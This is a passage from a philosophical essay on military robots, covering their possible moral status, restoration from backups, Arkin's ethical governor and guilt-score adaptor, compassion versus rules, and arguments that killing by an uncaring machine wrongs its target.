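The accounts agree most about the simplest robots and the most humanlike ones. Hardly anyone would say that Ukraine's current robot carts have a moral claim of their own, unless a crew's attachment is enough to create one. Schwitzgebel and Garza's *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015) argues that an AI that differed from humans in no morally relevant respect would deserve similar moral consideration. Humans would owe such an AI no less because they had made it, and might owe it more. If so, an army could not justify sending a soldier-like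 robot to its destruction by saying that it had built the robot for the job.

### What working dogs show

The dog-like robot may be the most useful of the four for thinking about war, because armies already send sentient animals into danger in place of soldiers. A dog trained to smell explosives walks ahead of a patrol and signals when it finds some. If it misses a mine, it may die instead of a soldier. The dog did not volunteer and does not know what a mine is. Most people accept this practice and also think the dog matters. It would be wrong to beat it, or to abandon it wounded when its handler could safely bring it back.

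These attitudes make sense if moral status comes in grades. Sparrow describes how people's concern increases from fish to dogs and elephants, and then to great apes. DeGrazia insists that even the lower grades are substantial, so a canary's interest in flying should not give way to somebody's wish for a pretty bird in a cage. But he thinks persons may also have rights that normally forbid others to sacrifice them for the common good. He finds it promising to base these rights on narrative identity, the ability to think of one's life as a kind of story.

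This helps address the doubt about whether robots' losses can be added up and traded against a soldier's death. It is reasonable to do this with the dog-like robot, just as a commander may reasonably risk a dog to save a private. The soldier-like robot would have rights, so a smaller total loss would not be enough to justify destroying it. The commander could still order it into danger, but only on the same terms as a soldier.

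People accept the use of detection dogs partly because armies risk them to save lives, good handlers keep the danger as low as they can, and the dogs usually survive. Supply robots fare much worse, since those near Kupiansk last only a few missions. If a unit lost its dogs at that rate, many people would want it to stop, or at least to show that it had no other way to protect its soldiers. So people's acceptance of working dogs would not by itself justify using dog-like robots as armies use robots today.

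It also matters whether the animal's death is part of the plan. In the Second World War the Soviet army trained dogs to run under German tanks with explosives strapped to their backs. These dogs could do their job only by dying, whereas a detection dog does its job best if it survives. Many people who are comfortable with detection dogs find the use of tank dogs repugnant. Ukraine's exploding carts are also destroyed in doing their job. Nobody needs to object to that while the carts feel nothing, but if they had feelings like a dog's, this would be one of the hardest uses of robots to defend.

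Armies can be wrong about what they owe to animals. The American military classed its dogs in Vietnam as equipment and left most of them behind when it withdrew. In 2000 Congress passed a law that made it easier for handlers to adopt retired dogs. DeGrazia notes that most scholars of animal ethics criticize many ordinary uses of animals, and some of them would presumably object to detection dogs too. The comparison therefore gives only limited support for using dog-like robots. Anyone who accepts using detection dogs should also accept some dangerous work for robots like them, under similar conditions.

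An army might come to own such robots without meaning to. DeGrazia warns that the advances that make robots better at their work might eventually make them sentient. If the robots best at dangerous jobs turn out to have feelings, their owners may find they have been exploiting them, and if the robots can also run their own lives, enslaving them. He doesn't show that more capable robots will be sentient, and better cameras and motors clearly need not make them so. A more worrying possibility starts with the fearful cart. Engineers might replace its single number with a richer system that anticipates damage, remembers where it happened and keeps the robot wary for hours afterwards. Each step could be a sensible way to lose fewer robots. The system might begin to feel something along the way without any step looking different to the engineers, and it is hard to know how anyone could test for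 feeling.

### Restoring a robot from a copy

A robot destroyed by a mine might be restored, unlike a dog or soldier killed by one. Engineers can copy most AI systems exactly, so an army could store a copy of a robot's software and memories and load it into a new body. In the hospital case, Sparrow supposes that switching off the AI destroys it permanently. Otherwise the officer's choice would be easy, because she could save the patient and restart the AI in the morning.

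In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* (2026), Schwitzgebel suggests that death may be a matter of degree for conscious AI people who can be restored from copies. He imagines one with human emotions, Shriya, who dies in a parachuting accident. A week later a new Shriya arrives, restored from a copy made five months earlier. She has no memory of those months, so it seems to her that she fell asleep in March and woke in August, and she must retake her knitting course. Schwitzgebel compares her to a video-game character who returns to a save point. If the last copy dated from when Shriya was five years old, her accident would be much more like an ordinary death, because the new Shriya would probably grow into a very different person.

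If a soldier-like robot is destroyed and the army restores it from a week-old copy, the robot loses a week. That week could include a friendship, or a promise to a wounded man that the restored robot doesn't remember making. This is a real loss, and a person would rightly object to a drug that wiped out a week of their life without their consent. But it is small next to a soldier's death. Suppose five robots would each lose a week clearing the road, while clearing it by hand would kill a soldier who would have lived another fifty years. Measured by time alone, the robots' total loss is about a five-hundredth of the soldier's. An army might then be justified in sending robots that were persons in place of human soldiers, even if the robots were more likely to hit a mine.

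This reasoning assumes that the restored robot is the one that hit the mine, or close enough to count. Suppose the army had loaded the copy into a second body as soon as it was made, a week before the explosion. Two robots would have been at work all week, and the mine would have killed one of them. The original case differs only in that the army loads the copy after the explosion. It is odd that this delay should mean the robot loses a week of memory instead of dying. Schwitzgebel gives a similar argument about whether a restored person should go to prison for crimes committed after the copy was made.

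In an excerpt from a longer paper, *New in Draft*, Schwitzgebel says that the death of a day-old duplicate seems much less tragic than that of an ordinary human. He says we can either keep a sharp line between death and survival and accept that many deaths will hardly matter, or keep the idea that death matters greatly and accept that it comes in degrees. On the second option, the degree might depend on how far the robot had come to differ from its copy, and perhaps also on how long it had lived independently. These measures give different results if two robots from the same copy spend twenty years on almost identical roads with different crews. Destroying one would erase few memories or habits that the other lacked, but it would end twenty years of independent life, and its crew would lose the robot they knew. For a week-old copy, both measures make the loss small.

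However, restoring a robot from a copy does not undo its pain. Suppose a drone sets the dog-like robot on fire and it burns for ten minutes before it stops working. The restored robot remembers nothing, but the pain was as bad as it would have been without a copy. A patient who wakes during surgery has also suffered, even if a drug later removes the memory. Restoration could even increase total suffering, because the army could send the same robot back to burn again, and commanders who thought it replaceable would have less reason to protect it.

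Relying on copies also raises a question of fairness. Schwitzgebel imagines firefighters who can rescue either two humans or two AI persons with seven-month-old copies, and he thinks they should probably save the humans. But if rescuers always put irreplaceable humans first, AI persons will never have fully equal rights. In an army, the same rule would send the soldier-like robot down the road every time. The robot might accept the rule as reasonable while its copies were recent and safe. Schwitzgebel holds that someone who deletes Shriya's copy wrongs her by putting her at risk, even if she never needs it. An army that relied on copies would owe its robots a duty to store the copies carefully and update them often, which is difficult at a front where jamming can cut a robot off. If the army lost a robot's only copy and sent the robot out anyway, the robot would be risking as much as a soldier.

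## Does a robot need emotions to make a soldier's moral decisions well?

Feelings might give a robot a claim to protection, but they might also change how it treats people in war. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that autonomous robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, partly because they would lack soldiers' emotions. His view contradicts the natural expectation that a machine with no feelings would be worse than a soldier at judging whom to spare. The US Army funded his research on the subject.

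One of Arkin's reasons, which also applied at the checkpoint, is that a robot has no need to protect itself, so it can wait where a frightened soldier might shoot. He told Fondazione Bassetti, an Italian foundation, that a robot being destroyed "means nothing from my perspective". Like Riesen, then, he assumes that the robot has no moral status. A robot that was afraid to die might be less able to wait.

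A robot could also do without anger. A soldier who has just watched a friend die may want revenge on whoever is nearest. Arkin also mentions *scenario fulfilment*, in which people under stress notice only the information that fits what they already believe. He thinks this is partly why the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Stress would not cause a robot to make this mistake, but its software could make a similar one if it gave too much weight to its first identification of an aircraft.

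Arkin's other reasons have little to do with emotion. Robots could carry better sensors and combine information faster. They could also report crimes by the soldiers beside them, which might deter such crimes. He claims only that robots could behave better than human soldiers, not perfectly, so his argument depends heavily on how those soldiers behave.

### What soldiers told the US Army

Arkin's main evidence about human soldiers is a survey that the US Army Surgeon General's office conducted in Iraq. Between August and October 2006, 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines answered it anonymously. About 10 per cent said they had mistreated civilians, which meant hitting or kicking someone, or damaging property, when it wasn't necessary. Seventeen per cent agreed that troops should treat all civilians as insurgents. Well over a third thought the military should allow torture to save a comrade or to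 get important information about insurgents.

| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that troops should treat civilians with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent civilian | 45% | 60% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging or destroying private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced an ethical situation in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

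An Army general was more reassuring in the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*. She said that anger is normal in troops who have seen friends killed, and that those who had such thoughts did not act on them. Many of the questions were about attitudes, and people often don't do what they say they would. But her remark is hard to reconcile with the one in ten who said they had mistreated civilians. The real share may be higher, since some people will not admit to a crime even anonymously.

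The figures also lack a baseline, so they can't show whether these troops were better or worse than those in other wars. According to *Toward Modeling and Automating Ethical Decision Making*, the survey team found no suitable questions in earlier research and had to write its own.

The survey gives Arkin some support on anger. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat civilians as those with low levels, and troops who had lost a team member also committed more violations. The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* reported that misconduct became more frequent as stress rose. Heavy fighting could lead to both anger and mistreatment, so this doesn't prove that one caused the other, but it would be surprising if anger played no part.

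Other results have less to do with anger. Troops who refuse to report a comrade are probably acting out of loyalty, and those who did not know how to respond may have needed clearer rules or better training. The survey team recommended more training in battlefield ethics. If such training works, robots should be compared with soldiers who have had it.

Emotions can also hold soldiers back. Arkin cites S. L. A. Marshall's claim, from interviews with 400 American soldiers in the Second World War, that only 15 per cent had fired at the enemy in an engagement, although 80 per cent had the chance. Historians have since questioned how Marshall reached this figure. If it's roughly right, one explanation is that many of the men were reluctant to kill. Arkin also reports the psychologist Dave Grossman's view that people who kill from a great distance can pretend their targets are not human, and so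 feel no regret. Arkin uses this to show how badly human restraint can fail, but it also suggests that restraint depends partly on feeling. A robot without feelings would need to be restrained in some other way.

### Rules that can stop a robot from firing

Arkin's substitute is a set of rules. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe a component called the *ethical governor*, after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. The robot's ordinary software proposes an attack, and the governor then makes three checks:

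1. It compares the attack with a list of prohibitions, which programmers have taken from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If the attack breaks even one, the governor blocks it.
2. It checks whether the rules of engagement require the robot to fire. If they don't, the robot holds its fire, even though no prohibition applies.
3. It looks for the weapon and aim that would do the least harm to civilians while still destroying the target. If even that would do too much harm for the target's importance, the robot does not fire.

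Arkin and colleagues tried this in a simulation, loosely based on a real event, in which an unmanned aircraft came across enemy fighters at a funeral. The ordinary software proposed an attack, but the governor blocked it because one of its rules protects cultural landmarks, and a cemetery counted as one. A human pilot might also have held fire, perhaps because attacking mourners seemed shameful. If the same men buried their friend in an open field, that feeling might still stop the pilot, but the landmark rule would not apply, though somebody could write another rule that did.

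The governor can apply its rules only to what the robot has recognised. Arkin and colleagues assumed that robots would one day tell fighters from civilians reliably, but accepted that the technology of the time could not do so in most situations. The simulation gave the governor correct facts, so it tested only whether the right decision followed from them. In a real war, the robot might mistake mourners for a platoon preparing to attack.

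### A robot with a guilt score

In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin cites research suggesting that emotions help people reason well, and he thinks moral emotions could improve a robot's behaviour. He plans to leave out the emotions that push soldiers towards killing and add functional versions of some that restrain them.

*An ethical adaptor* (Arkin and Ulam, 2009) begins with guilt, which people feel about a particular act and which often leads them to behave differently afterwards. Shame is less useful for changing behavior because it concerns being a bad person. The robot's guilt is a functional emotion, a number like the fearful cart's number for nearby explosions. Arkin and colleagues state that they do not mean the robot feels anything.

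The adaptor works as follows:

1. Before the robot fires, the governor estimates how much harm the attack will do to civilians and their buildings.
2. Afterwards the robot estimates the harm it actually did, using its own sensors and reports from people on the ground.
3. If the actual harm exceeds the estimate by more than a set margin, the guilt score rises. Criticism from an operator can also raise it.
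4. The score has several thresholds. As it passes them, the robot loses its weapons one class at a time, starting with the most destructive. At the maximum score it loses them all, but it can still do other work, such as scouting.
5. The score never falls during a mission. A robot gets its weapons back only after a review, or if an operator overrides the adaptor and accepts responsibility for doing so.

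The amount of guilt that an attack adds is

guilt = *a* × (*β* − *θ*).

Here *β* measures how bad the result was, and *θ* is a threshold that the army sets for the robot before the mission. The factor *a* is 1 for a mission of low importance, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high, so the same harm adds less guilt when the mission matters more.

The adaptor calculates *β* by adding up points for four kinds of harm and for operator criticism. Each civilian casualty adds 1 point. Civilian casualties beyond what the target's importance allowed add 50 points per step of misjudgement, and excessive damage to civilian buildings adds 25. Any casualty on the robot's own side sets the score to the maximum. Arkin and colleagues chose these values arbitrarily, to show that the system runs.

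In their demonstration, an unmanned helicopter on a mission of medium importance drops a guided bomb, having predicted no harm to civilians. The bomb kills two civilians and badly damages a building. The adaptor counts each of the two bad predictions as one step of misjudgement, so the guilt is 0.75 × (2 + 50 + 25) = 57.75 out of 100. The helicopter loses its bombs and has to use missiles on the next target. The missiles cause more civilian casualties, guilt reaches 100, and the helicopter loses the rest of its weapons.

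As an invented example of how the thresholds work, suppose an armed ground robot carries rockets, a grenade launcher and a machine gun. It loses the rockets when its score passes 30, the launcher at 60 and the machine gun at 100. Assume *θ* is zero and the robot predicts no civilian harm each time it fires. The table shows the same four events on a mission of medium importance and on one of high importance.

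| Event | Points before scaling | Total, medium importance | Total, high importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rocket kills a farmer | 1 + 50 = 51 | 38.25: loses rockets | 25.5 |
| A grenade brings down an empty house | 25 | 57 | 38: loses rockets |
| An operator criticises the grenade attack | 8 | 63: loses launcher | 42 |
| The machine gun kills a passer-by | 1 + 50 = 51 | 101.25: loses machine gun | 67.5: loses launcher |

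After killing the same two people, the robot ends up unarmed on the medium mission but still has its machine gun on the important one. The law allows more incidental harm for a more valuable target, and a commander might defend the difference that way, but the governor already accounts for the target's value when it decides whether to fire. The farmer's death was a mistake on both missions, and the importance of the mission doesn't make the robot's next prediction more reliable.

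The score also differs from human guilt because it mostly measures how wrong the robot's predictions were. Suppose the robot correctly predicts that an attack will kill ten civilians, and the rules allow it because the target is important enough. On the medium mission, those ten deaths would add at most 7.5 points, compared with 38.25 for the one farmer nobody expected to hit. Many soldiers would feel worse about the ten. Tracking prediction errors is sensible in a weapon, but the score could be called an error count without changing how the robot works.

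Arkin and Ulam showed only that their adaptor works as designed in a simulation, so there's no evidence that it would save civilians in a real war. *Ethical Robots*, in Communications of the ACM, reported that it was unclear when the Defense Department would use Arkin's system, "if ever".

### Would real guilt work better?

Kevin LaGrandeur (2015), in *Could Artificial Morals and Emotions Make Robots Safer?*, objects that the software's guilt comes only after the robot has done something terrible. In the invented mission, the farmer is dead before the robot loses any weapon. People can dread guilt in advance, so a soldier may hold his fire because he knows he could not live with having killed a child. The adaptor does nothing similar. In Arkin's design, the governor is meant to prevent the first mistake, so LaGrandeur's objection shows that a guilt score can't replace good rules, though Arkin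 never suggested that it could.

LaGrandeur also points out that few situations in war are identical, and asks how many atrocities a literal-minded robot would have to commit before it had learned to avoid them all. This would be a serious problem if the robot had to recognise that a new situation resembled an old one, but the adaptor doesn't depend on that. Once the adaptor has disabled the robot's rockets, the robot can't use them for the rest of the mission, even in a very different situation.

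The adaptor avoids LaGrandeur's problem because its response is crude and only takes away the robot's more destructive weapons. This does not always make bystanders safer, since a robot that had lost its guided missiles might spray a street with a machine gun. Arkin and colleagues also planned, but had not built, a more specific kind of learning, in which a review after the mission could add new prohibitions to the governor's list. LaGrandeur's objection applies to that part of the design. A rule against firing rockets near that particular farm would be nearly useless, so someone would have to work out what went wrong and write a rule general enough to help elsewhere.

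LaGrandeur also complains that Arkin reduces guilt to a variable that is either true or false, when real guilt comes in degrees. He was discussing an earlier report that Arkin wrote for the Defense Department. Arkin and colleagues restate a simple rule under which the robot may fire until its guilt passes a maximum and may not fire after that. The result is all or nothing, but the guilt is still a number that can rise gradually. In the adaptor, the consequences are gradual too, because the robot loses one class of weapon at a time. Arkin and Ulam published that version six years before LaGrandeur wrote, so his complaint does not apply to it.

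LaGrandeur's remaining objection is that if engineers could make a robot that really felt guilt, they would have created a being that might suffer, or even try to destroy itself. This objection does not apply to Arkin's robot, whose guilt is only a number, but it matters for anyone who thinks the number is a poor imitation and wants to build a robot with real guilt.

Guilt changes people's behaviour partly because it hurts. Engineers can control a robot more directly by connecting a guilt score to its weapons. If the robot also felt the guilt, the army would have no better control over those weapons, and the robot would suffer.

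Human guilt can also help people understand what they did wrong, as well as restrain them. A soldier who feels guilty about the farmer may go over the shot, think about the farmer's family, and realise that he had stopped looking for people in the fields. This could make him more careful in ways that no rule about rockets would capture. But guilt can mislead too, since soldiers sometimes blame themselves for deaths they could not have prevented. Whether a robot could gain the understanding without the pain is an open question, and the adaptor doesn't help to answer it, because its score doesn't record what the robot did wrong.

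### The child who watched the patrol

Compassion is the most obvious omission from Arkin's design. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), written for the Army, summarises an opinion survey in which 59 per cent of respondents thought sympathy would be beneficial in a military robot and 49 per cent thought guilt would be. Seventy-five per cent were against anger. The typical respondent was a well-educated American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties who liked technology, so the results may not reflect what most people think.

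Arkin and colleagues say that compassion was hard to include because researchers had few models of it that a programmer could use. They argue that the laws of war already contain much of what compassion requires, such as protection for civilians and the wounded, so a robot that strictly obeyed those laws would already be showing compassion. This reply is harder to defend when the law seems to allow a killing that a decent person would refuse to carry out.

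István Zárdai (2023), in *Why Autonomous Agents Should Not Be Built for War*, describes an American patrol in Afghanistan approaching a house that had sheltered Taliban fighters. The people there sent out a young child to look after the livestock and see where the Americans were. She kept looking openly at them. The soldiers had intelligence that an ambush was likely, and Zárdai says they could have treated her as a combatant because she was gathering information that endangered them. The soldiers did not shoot her, and they dispersed.

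Zárdai considers whether the soldiers were following an absolute ban on killing children or acting from something like compassion. He thinks a ban is unlikely, because the rules of war allow soldiers to target children in a few very specific cases, and armies have done so. He therefore finds it plausible that emotion played some part. The soldiers may have pitied the child, or thought of their own children and imagined her family's grief. The example is part of his wider argument that only beings much like humans should make such decisions.

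He is probably right that the soldiers felt something. But ruling out an absolute ban does not rule out other rules. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not ratified, requires soldiers to treat a person as a civilian if they are in doubt. There was good reason for doubt about this child, since someone minding animals has a reason to be outside, and most children would stare at a group of armed strangers. The soldiers may also have had practical reasons not to fire, since a shot would have revealed their position to everyone nearby.

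A robot could make the same choice by following a rule. If its programmers told it never to fire on an unarmed child, and to move away if it could, it would spare this child every time. It could also take more risks to spare people than the patrol could, because the army might lose only equipment in an ambush. In this case a better rule would work as well as compassion, and the result would not depend on who was on duty that day.

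Compassion can also be unfair. People feel more of it for children than for adults, and often feel it most for those who remind them of their own families. A bearded man of twenty doing what the girl did might get much less pity, although he could be just as innocent. Soldiers also feel compassion for each other, which might be a reason to shoot the child before the ambush began. The Iraq survey gives some reason to fear that the patrol would have treated her worse if its members had lost a friend the day before.

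A different weakness of rules is that someone has to think of each case beforehand. A fifteen-year-old boy might carry ammunition to Taliban fighters because they are holding his sister. The law may well allow soldiers to shoot him. A soldier who sees that the boy is crying and keeps looking back at a house might guess that someone is forcing him, and could then shout, fire a warning shot, or wait for him to put the ammunition down. Engineers could write a rule for crying boys who carry ammunition, but it would not cover a woman who laughs because she is terrified.

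Some philosophers conclude that nobody could ever write down all of morality as a set of rules, or that the set would be too complicated to use. In *A Case for ‘Killer Robots’*, Arandjelović replies that moral judgement is hard to reduce to rules only because people disagree with each other, and even one person judges similar cases differently. He thinks it's a double standard to demand from machines a consistency that humans lack. Another objection is that applying a principle takes interpretation, which no machine could do mechanically. He answers that human brains obey the laws of physics too.

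Inconsistency is surely part of why two soldiers reach different decisions, but they may also have noticed different things, and one of them may have noticed something important. The brain shows that a physical system can make good moral judgements, but not that a system without emotions can, because emotions are part of what happens in the brain. A robot might not need a complete list of rules. Its makers could train it on many examples, as they already do to make software recognise objects, and it might learn to respond well to cases that nobody had described.

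Such a robot could even have functional compassion without needing to feel pity. An internal signal might rise when somebody vulnerable came into view. The robot would then need stronger evidence before it fired, and it would spend longer looking for alternatives. This is more flexible than a rule about children, because the signal could affect many decisions at once, including where the robot looked next. With the boy, it might lead the robot to keep its camera on his face and the house behind him.

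A robot without emotions would still have to recognise who was vulnerable, and feeling may help with this. People recognise fear and grief in others partly because they have felt both themselves. A robot that had learned only from pictures might recognise fear in faces like those it had seen but do badly with others. Engineers could test this by showing the robot new cases and comparing its choices with those of experienced soldiers. Good results would show that it behaved well in those cases, but not whether it felt anything. Bad results wouldn't prove that it failed for lack of feeling.

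### Keeping robots where rules are enough

An army may not need to settle any of this before it uses autonomous weapons. Arandjelović quotes the philosopher Susanne Burri, who wrote in 2018 that such robots "don't have to be morally sophisticated deliberators" to avoid nearly all wrongful harm. Under her proposal, a conscientious commander could send them only into settings where he can say in advance what would make an attack permissible, so the robots would just have to check whether those conditions hold. They would not have to replace soldiers everywhere or plan whole missions.

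Zárdai is closer to this view than his example suggests. He says automatic weapons would not be controversial if a person confirmed the targets, or if the army managed the battlefield so that the weapons could not injure civilians or allies. Arandjelović accepts that Burri's proposal would make some use of robots permissible, but he finds it needlessly limiting. It would be strange to keep robots out of villages if they made better decisions than soldiers there too, but somebody would first have to show that they did, which is much easier in a simple setting than in a complicated one.

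Burri's proposal depends on the setting staying as the commander found it. Suppose that, after careful checks, he posts a robot on a causeway that only enemy lorries have been using, with orders to destroy any vehicle that crosses. The chance that a civilian vehicle will arrive in any given hour is 1 per cent. The chance that at least one will arrive is about 8 per cent over an eight-hour night and about 82 per cent over a week. The robot would be as reliable as before, but the commander's judgement would be out of date, so he would need to limit how long the robot stayed and keep checking who was using the road.

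Keeping civilians away is also not enough, because soldiers can surrender or be too badly wounded to fight. The governor's rule for such cases is that the robot calls friendly forces to take the person prisoner, but the robot must first recognise that the person is surrendering or wounded. An autonomous weapon might have no category for a cardboard sign like the one that the operators of Ukraine's explosive carts understood. Burri's proposal therefore suits settings in which people seldom surrender at close range, such as defending a ship against incoming missiles, rather than all settings without civilians.

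A commander would have to keep patrols near inhabited villages for soldiers, or for robots under a person's control. Remote control would keep the soldiers out of danger, but only while the radio link worked, and both sides in Ukraine try hard to jam each other's links. An army that wanted to send robots on such patrols even when the link might fail would have a strong reason to build robots that could judge these situations as well as a good soldier does.

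## Is being killed by a machine that cannot care about moral reasons a distinct wrong?

Suppose engineers built a robot for those patrols that chose its targets as well as a good soldier would. It recognises surrender, holds its fire when in doubt, and spares the boy who carries ammunition only because someone is holding his sister. But it feels nothing and cares about nobody. It shoots an enemy rifleman who is about to fire on the village. A conscientious soldier would have shot him at the same moment and in the same way. Does the rifleman have a complaint against the robot's army that he would not have had against the soldier's?

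Arkin's case for robots depends on how well they perform, so it gives the rifleman no special reason to object to being killed by a robot rather than a soldier. Several philosophers think the rifleman has such a reason, though they disagree about what the robot lacks.

### Rules and reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser gave two arguments against autonomous weapons in 2015. The first argument, as Madock (2024), in *Robot warfare*, summarises it, goes roughly like this:

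1. Deciding whom to kill takes moral judgement.
2. No set of rules can capture moral judgement.
3. A machine can only follow rules.
4. So a machine cannot make these decisions as a good soldier does.

Philosophers of rival schools accept the second premise, though Arandjelović disputes it. The third is weaker because a robot might learn from examples instead, as MacIntosh (2016) also argues in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*. Two of the three philosophers, Jenkins and Purves, soon seemed less worried. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), they cited AlphaGo, a program that had beaten one of the world's best Go players, as evidence that machines can outperform people without understanding what they are doing. But a game of Go has a clear winner, which moral decisions often lack, so the comparison proves less than they suggest. In any case, the first argument is a prediction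 that machines will decide badly, so it gives the rifleman no complaint against a robot that decides well.

The second argument would apply even to a perfect robot:

1. It is wrong to let something decide whom to kill if it will not decide for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason takes mental states such as beliefs and desires, which probably require consciousness.
3. A machine has no such states.
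4. So a machine acts for no reasons at all, and therefore not for the right ones.
5. So it is wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think a machine's inability to care about moral reasons is a strong reason against autonomous weapons, but one that much better performance could outweigh. They accept the odd consequence that their argument counts against a landmine designed to spare farmers but not against an ordinary one, which doesn't select its victims. They add that sparing the farmers would still be a moral improvement.

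Madock objects that machines do have reasons for their decisions, although these reasons are hard to discover and unlike human ones. In one sense, the robot's reason for firing was that the rifleman was aiming at the village. But a smoke alarm also sounds because there is smoke, without regarding the smoke as a reason to wake anyone. A robot that compared several options and could defend its choice would be harder to classify.

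### The soldier who does not care

To support the first premise of the second argument, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser describe a soldier fighting in a just war. He kills only people whom the laws of war allow him to kill, but he does it out of racial hatred. Most people think his army should not send him. They then describe a second soldier who also follows every rule, but who is indifferent to other people's deaths and does not consider moral reasons in his decisions. They argue that if it is wrong to send this man, it is also wrong to send the robot.

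Some reasons to keep the indifferent soldier at home have little to do with what he owes the rifleman. A man who doesn't care about killing might stop following the rules when nobody is watching. The example assumes he won't, but that is hard to believe of a real person, and this doubt may cause much of the unease. The doubt need not extend to the robot, whose behaviour engineers could test in thousands of trials. The soldier might also frighten his comrades, or endanger his neighbours when he goes home.

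Suppose the indifferent soldier and a conscientious one fire at the rifleman together. One bullet kills him, and nobody finds out whose it was. If killing without moral motives is a distinct wrong, then whether the rifleman suffered it depends on whose bullet killed him. That seems unlikely. A defender could reply that people can suffer wrongs they never learn about, as when a wife never discovers her husband's affair. But the husband promised to be faithful, and it is much less clear that anyone owes an enemy a particular motive.

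The example may instead show a fault in the army. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept that some sociopaths get past recruiters, and say that a policy of deploying large numbers of them would be different. They are surely right, but such a policy could be bad because of what it does to the army, or what it reveals about the government, without further wronging each man who is shot.

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Purves and Jenkins, now writing with Skerker, raise another difficulty. They say the argument "cuts both ways", because a robot that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either. Suppose that, as far as motive goes, killing from hatred is three times as bad as killing for no reason, and killing for the right reasons is not bad at all. If soldiers kill 100 enemies, 20 from hatred and the rest for the right reasons, their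 motives add up to 60 units of badness, compared with 100 for robots that kill the same number. If the soldiers kill 40 from hatred, their total rises to 120, which is worse than the robots' total. Nobody knows the real proportion. The Iraq survey that Arkin cites asked how troops treated civilians, so it is weak evidence of why they fired at enemy fighters.

### Respect for the enemy

Sparrow's 2016 argument comes from Thomas Nagel's essay *War and Massacre* (1972) and does not depend on how often soldiers have good motives. Nagel holds that war is a relation between people, and that even in war, whatever one person deliberately does to another must be aimed at him "as a subject". For example, a soldier may shoot a man who is firing a machine gun, because the soldier is responding to what the man is doing, but he may not shoot the man's daughter to make him stop, even if that would save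 lives. Sparrow takes Nagel to mean that an attacker must have a relationship of respect with his target, and must recognise what makes that person someone he may attack.

An autonomous weapon might damage this relationship in two ways. Nobody may have decided that the rifleman should die, because the robot picked him out after an officer sent it on patrol. Or the officer may have killed him, using the robot as a tool, and shown contempt by killing him that way. Sparrow sees a problem with the first suggestion, since an officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates does not know whom it will kill either. He relies more on the second, and compares sending a robot with mutilating a corpse. Mutilating a corpse is a war crime, even though the dead man feels nothing, because it expresses disrespect for his humanity. What counts as mutilation depends partly on convention, and Sparrow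 thinks the public's revulsion at killer robots shows that a similar convention makes sending them disrespectful.

Sparrow acknowledged in an interview with Ethics & International Affairs (2016) that conventions can change. People might stop seeing it as disrespectful to send a robot to kill, in which case, on his account, the rifleman's complaint could disappear even though the robot had not changed. Or they might come to see refusing to send one as part of being an ethical soldier, which is what Sparrow hopes will happen.

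It is also hard to tell exactly what people find revolting. Someone horrified by killer robots may be picturing them shooting children, which this robot would not do. If people changed their minds after seeing how it behaved, they were probably worried about its reliability. Skerker and colleagues similarly warn against treating surveys of public feeling as decisive.

Jenkins and Purves reply that autonomous weapons only seem to differ from accepted ones. An artillery crew shelling a ridge has no more of a personal relationship with the men on it than the robot's commander has with the rifleman. They add that if an army may send soldiers, and robots would kill fewer civilians, sending the robots is consistent with respect. Fewer civilian deaths would not help the rifleman, but Skerker and colleagues point out that a robot better at recognising surrender would give enemy soldiers more assurance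 that they would live if they gave up.

In *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016), Sparrow defends the idea that some weapons are evil in themselves. He rejects two common explanations of what makes them evil. He argues that it can't be their inability to spare civilians, because an army can fence off and mark a minefield, and that it can't be the suffering they cause, because many permitted weapons cause terrible suffering too. Skerker and colleagues say he puts robots in this category partly because robots fail to acknowledge the humanity of their targets. They reply that poison gas, napalm and starvation are gratuitously cruel, and autonomous weapons need not be. Sparrow is right that cruelty does not neatly separate banned weapons from permitted ones, but this doesn't show that disrespect separates them, or that a robot firing ordinary bullets is disrespectful.

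The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons and Decision Support* gives a related argument that does not depend on convention. Immanuel Kant held that it is wrong to treat people merely as means. If so, it also seems wrong to let a mere means, such as a machine, decide how to treat people. But some defibrillators analyse a patient's heartbeat and deliver a shock without anyone pressing a button, and hardly anybody thinks this insults the patient. If an autonomous weapon does wrong a soldier, it must be because it kills him, and the argument does not explain why killing is different.

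### A permission the robot cannot hold

Skerker and colleagues offer such an explanation. They agree with Sparrow that autonomous weapons disrespect their targets, but think he has not found the reason. They start by asking why an ordinary soldier does not violate the rifleman's right to life:

1. By joining an army, the rifleman gives up his right against attack by enemy soldiers who follow the rules. They give up the same right against him.
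2. He can give up this right only to a being that can have duties, and such a being must understand the value of human life.
3. To understand that, it must value its own life and know what it is to face death.
4. The robot does neither, so the rifleman has not given it permission to kill him.
5. The officer cannot pass his own permission on to the robot, just as an accountant who may read a client's papers may not send them to another firm.

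The robot therefore violates the rifleman's right, even though a soldier could have shot him without violating it. This argument avoids the difficulty about motives because the killer needs only the capacity to act on moral reasons, so a soldier who kills out of hatred still has permission. Skerker and colleagues think the robot is in an even worse position than a sociopath, who at least values his own life.

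Skerker and colleagues apply the first step of their argument to volunteers and leave aside the more complicated case of conscripts, though many of the men fighting in Ukraine are conscripts. They know that their account of soldiers' rights is controversial and present the argument as an explanation of why many people find autonomous weapons grotesque. One of the three says in a footnote that he would mind being killed by a robot no more than being killed by a terrorist.

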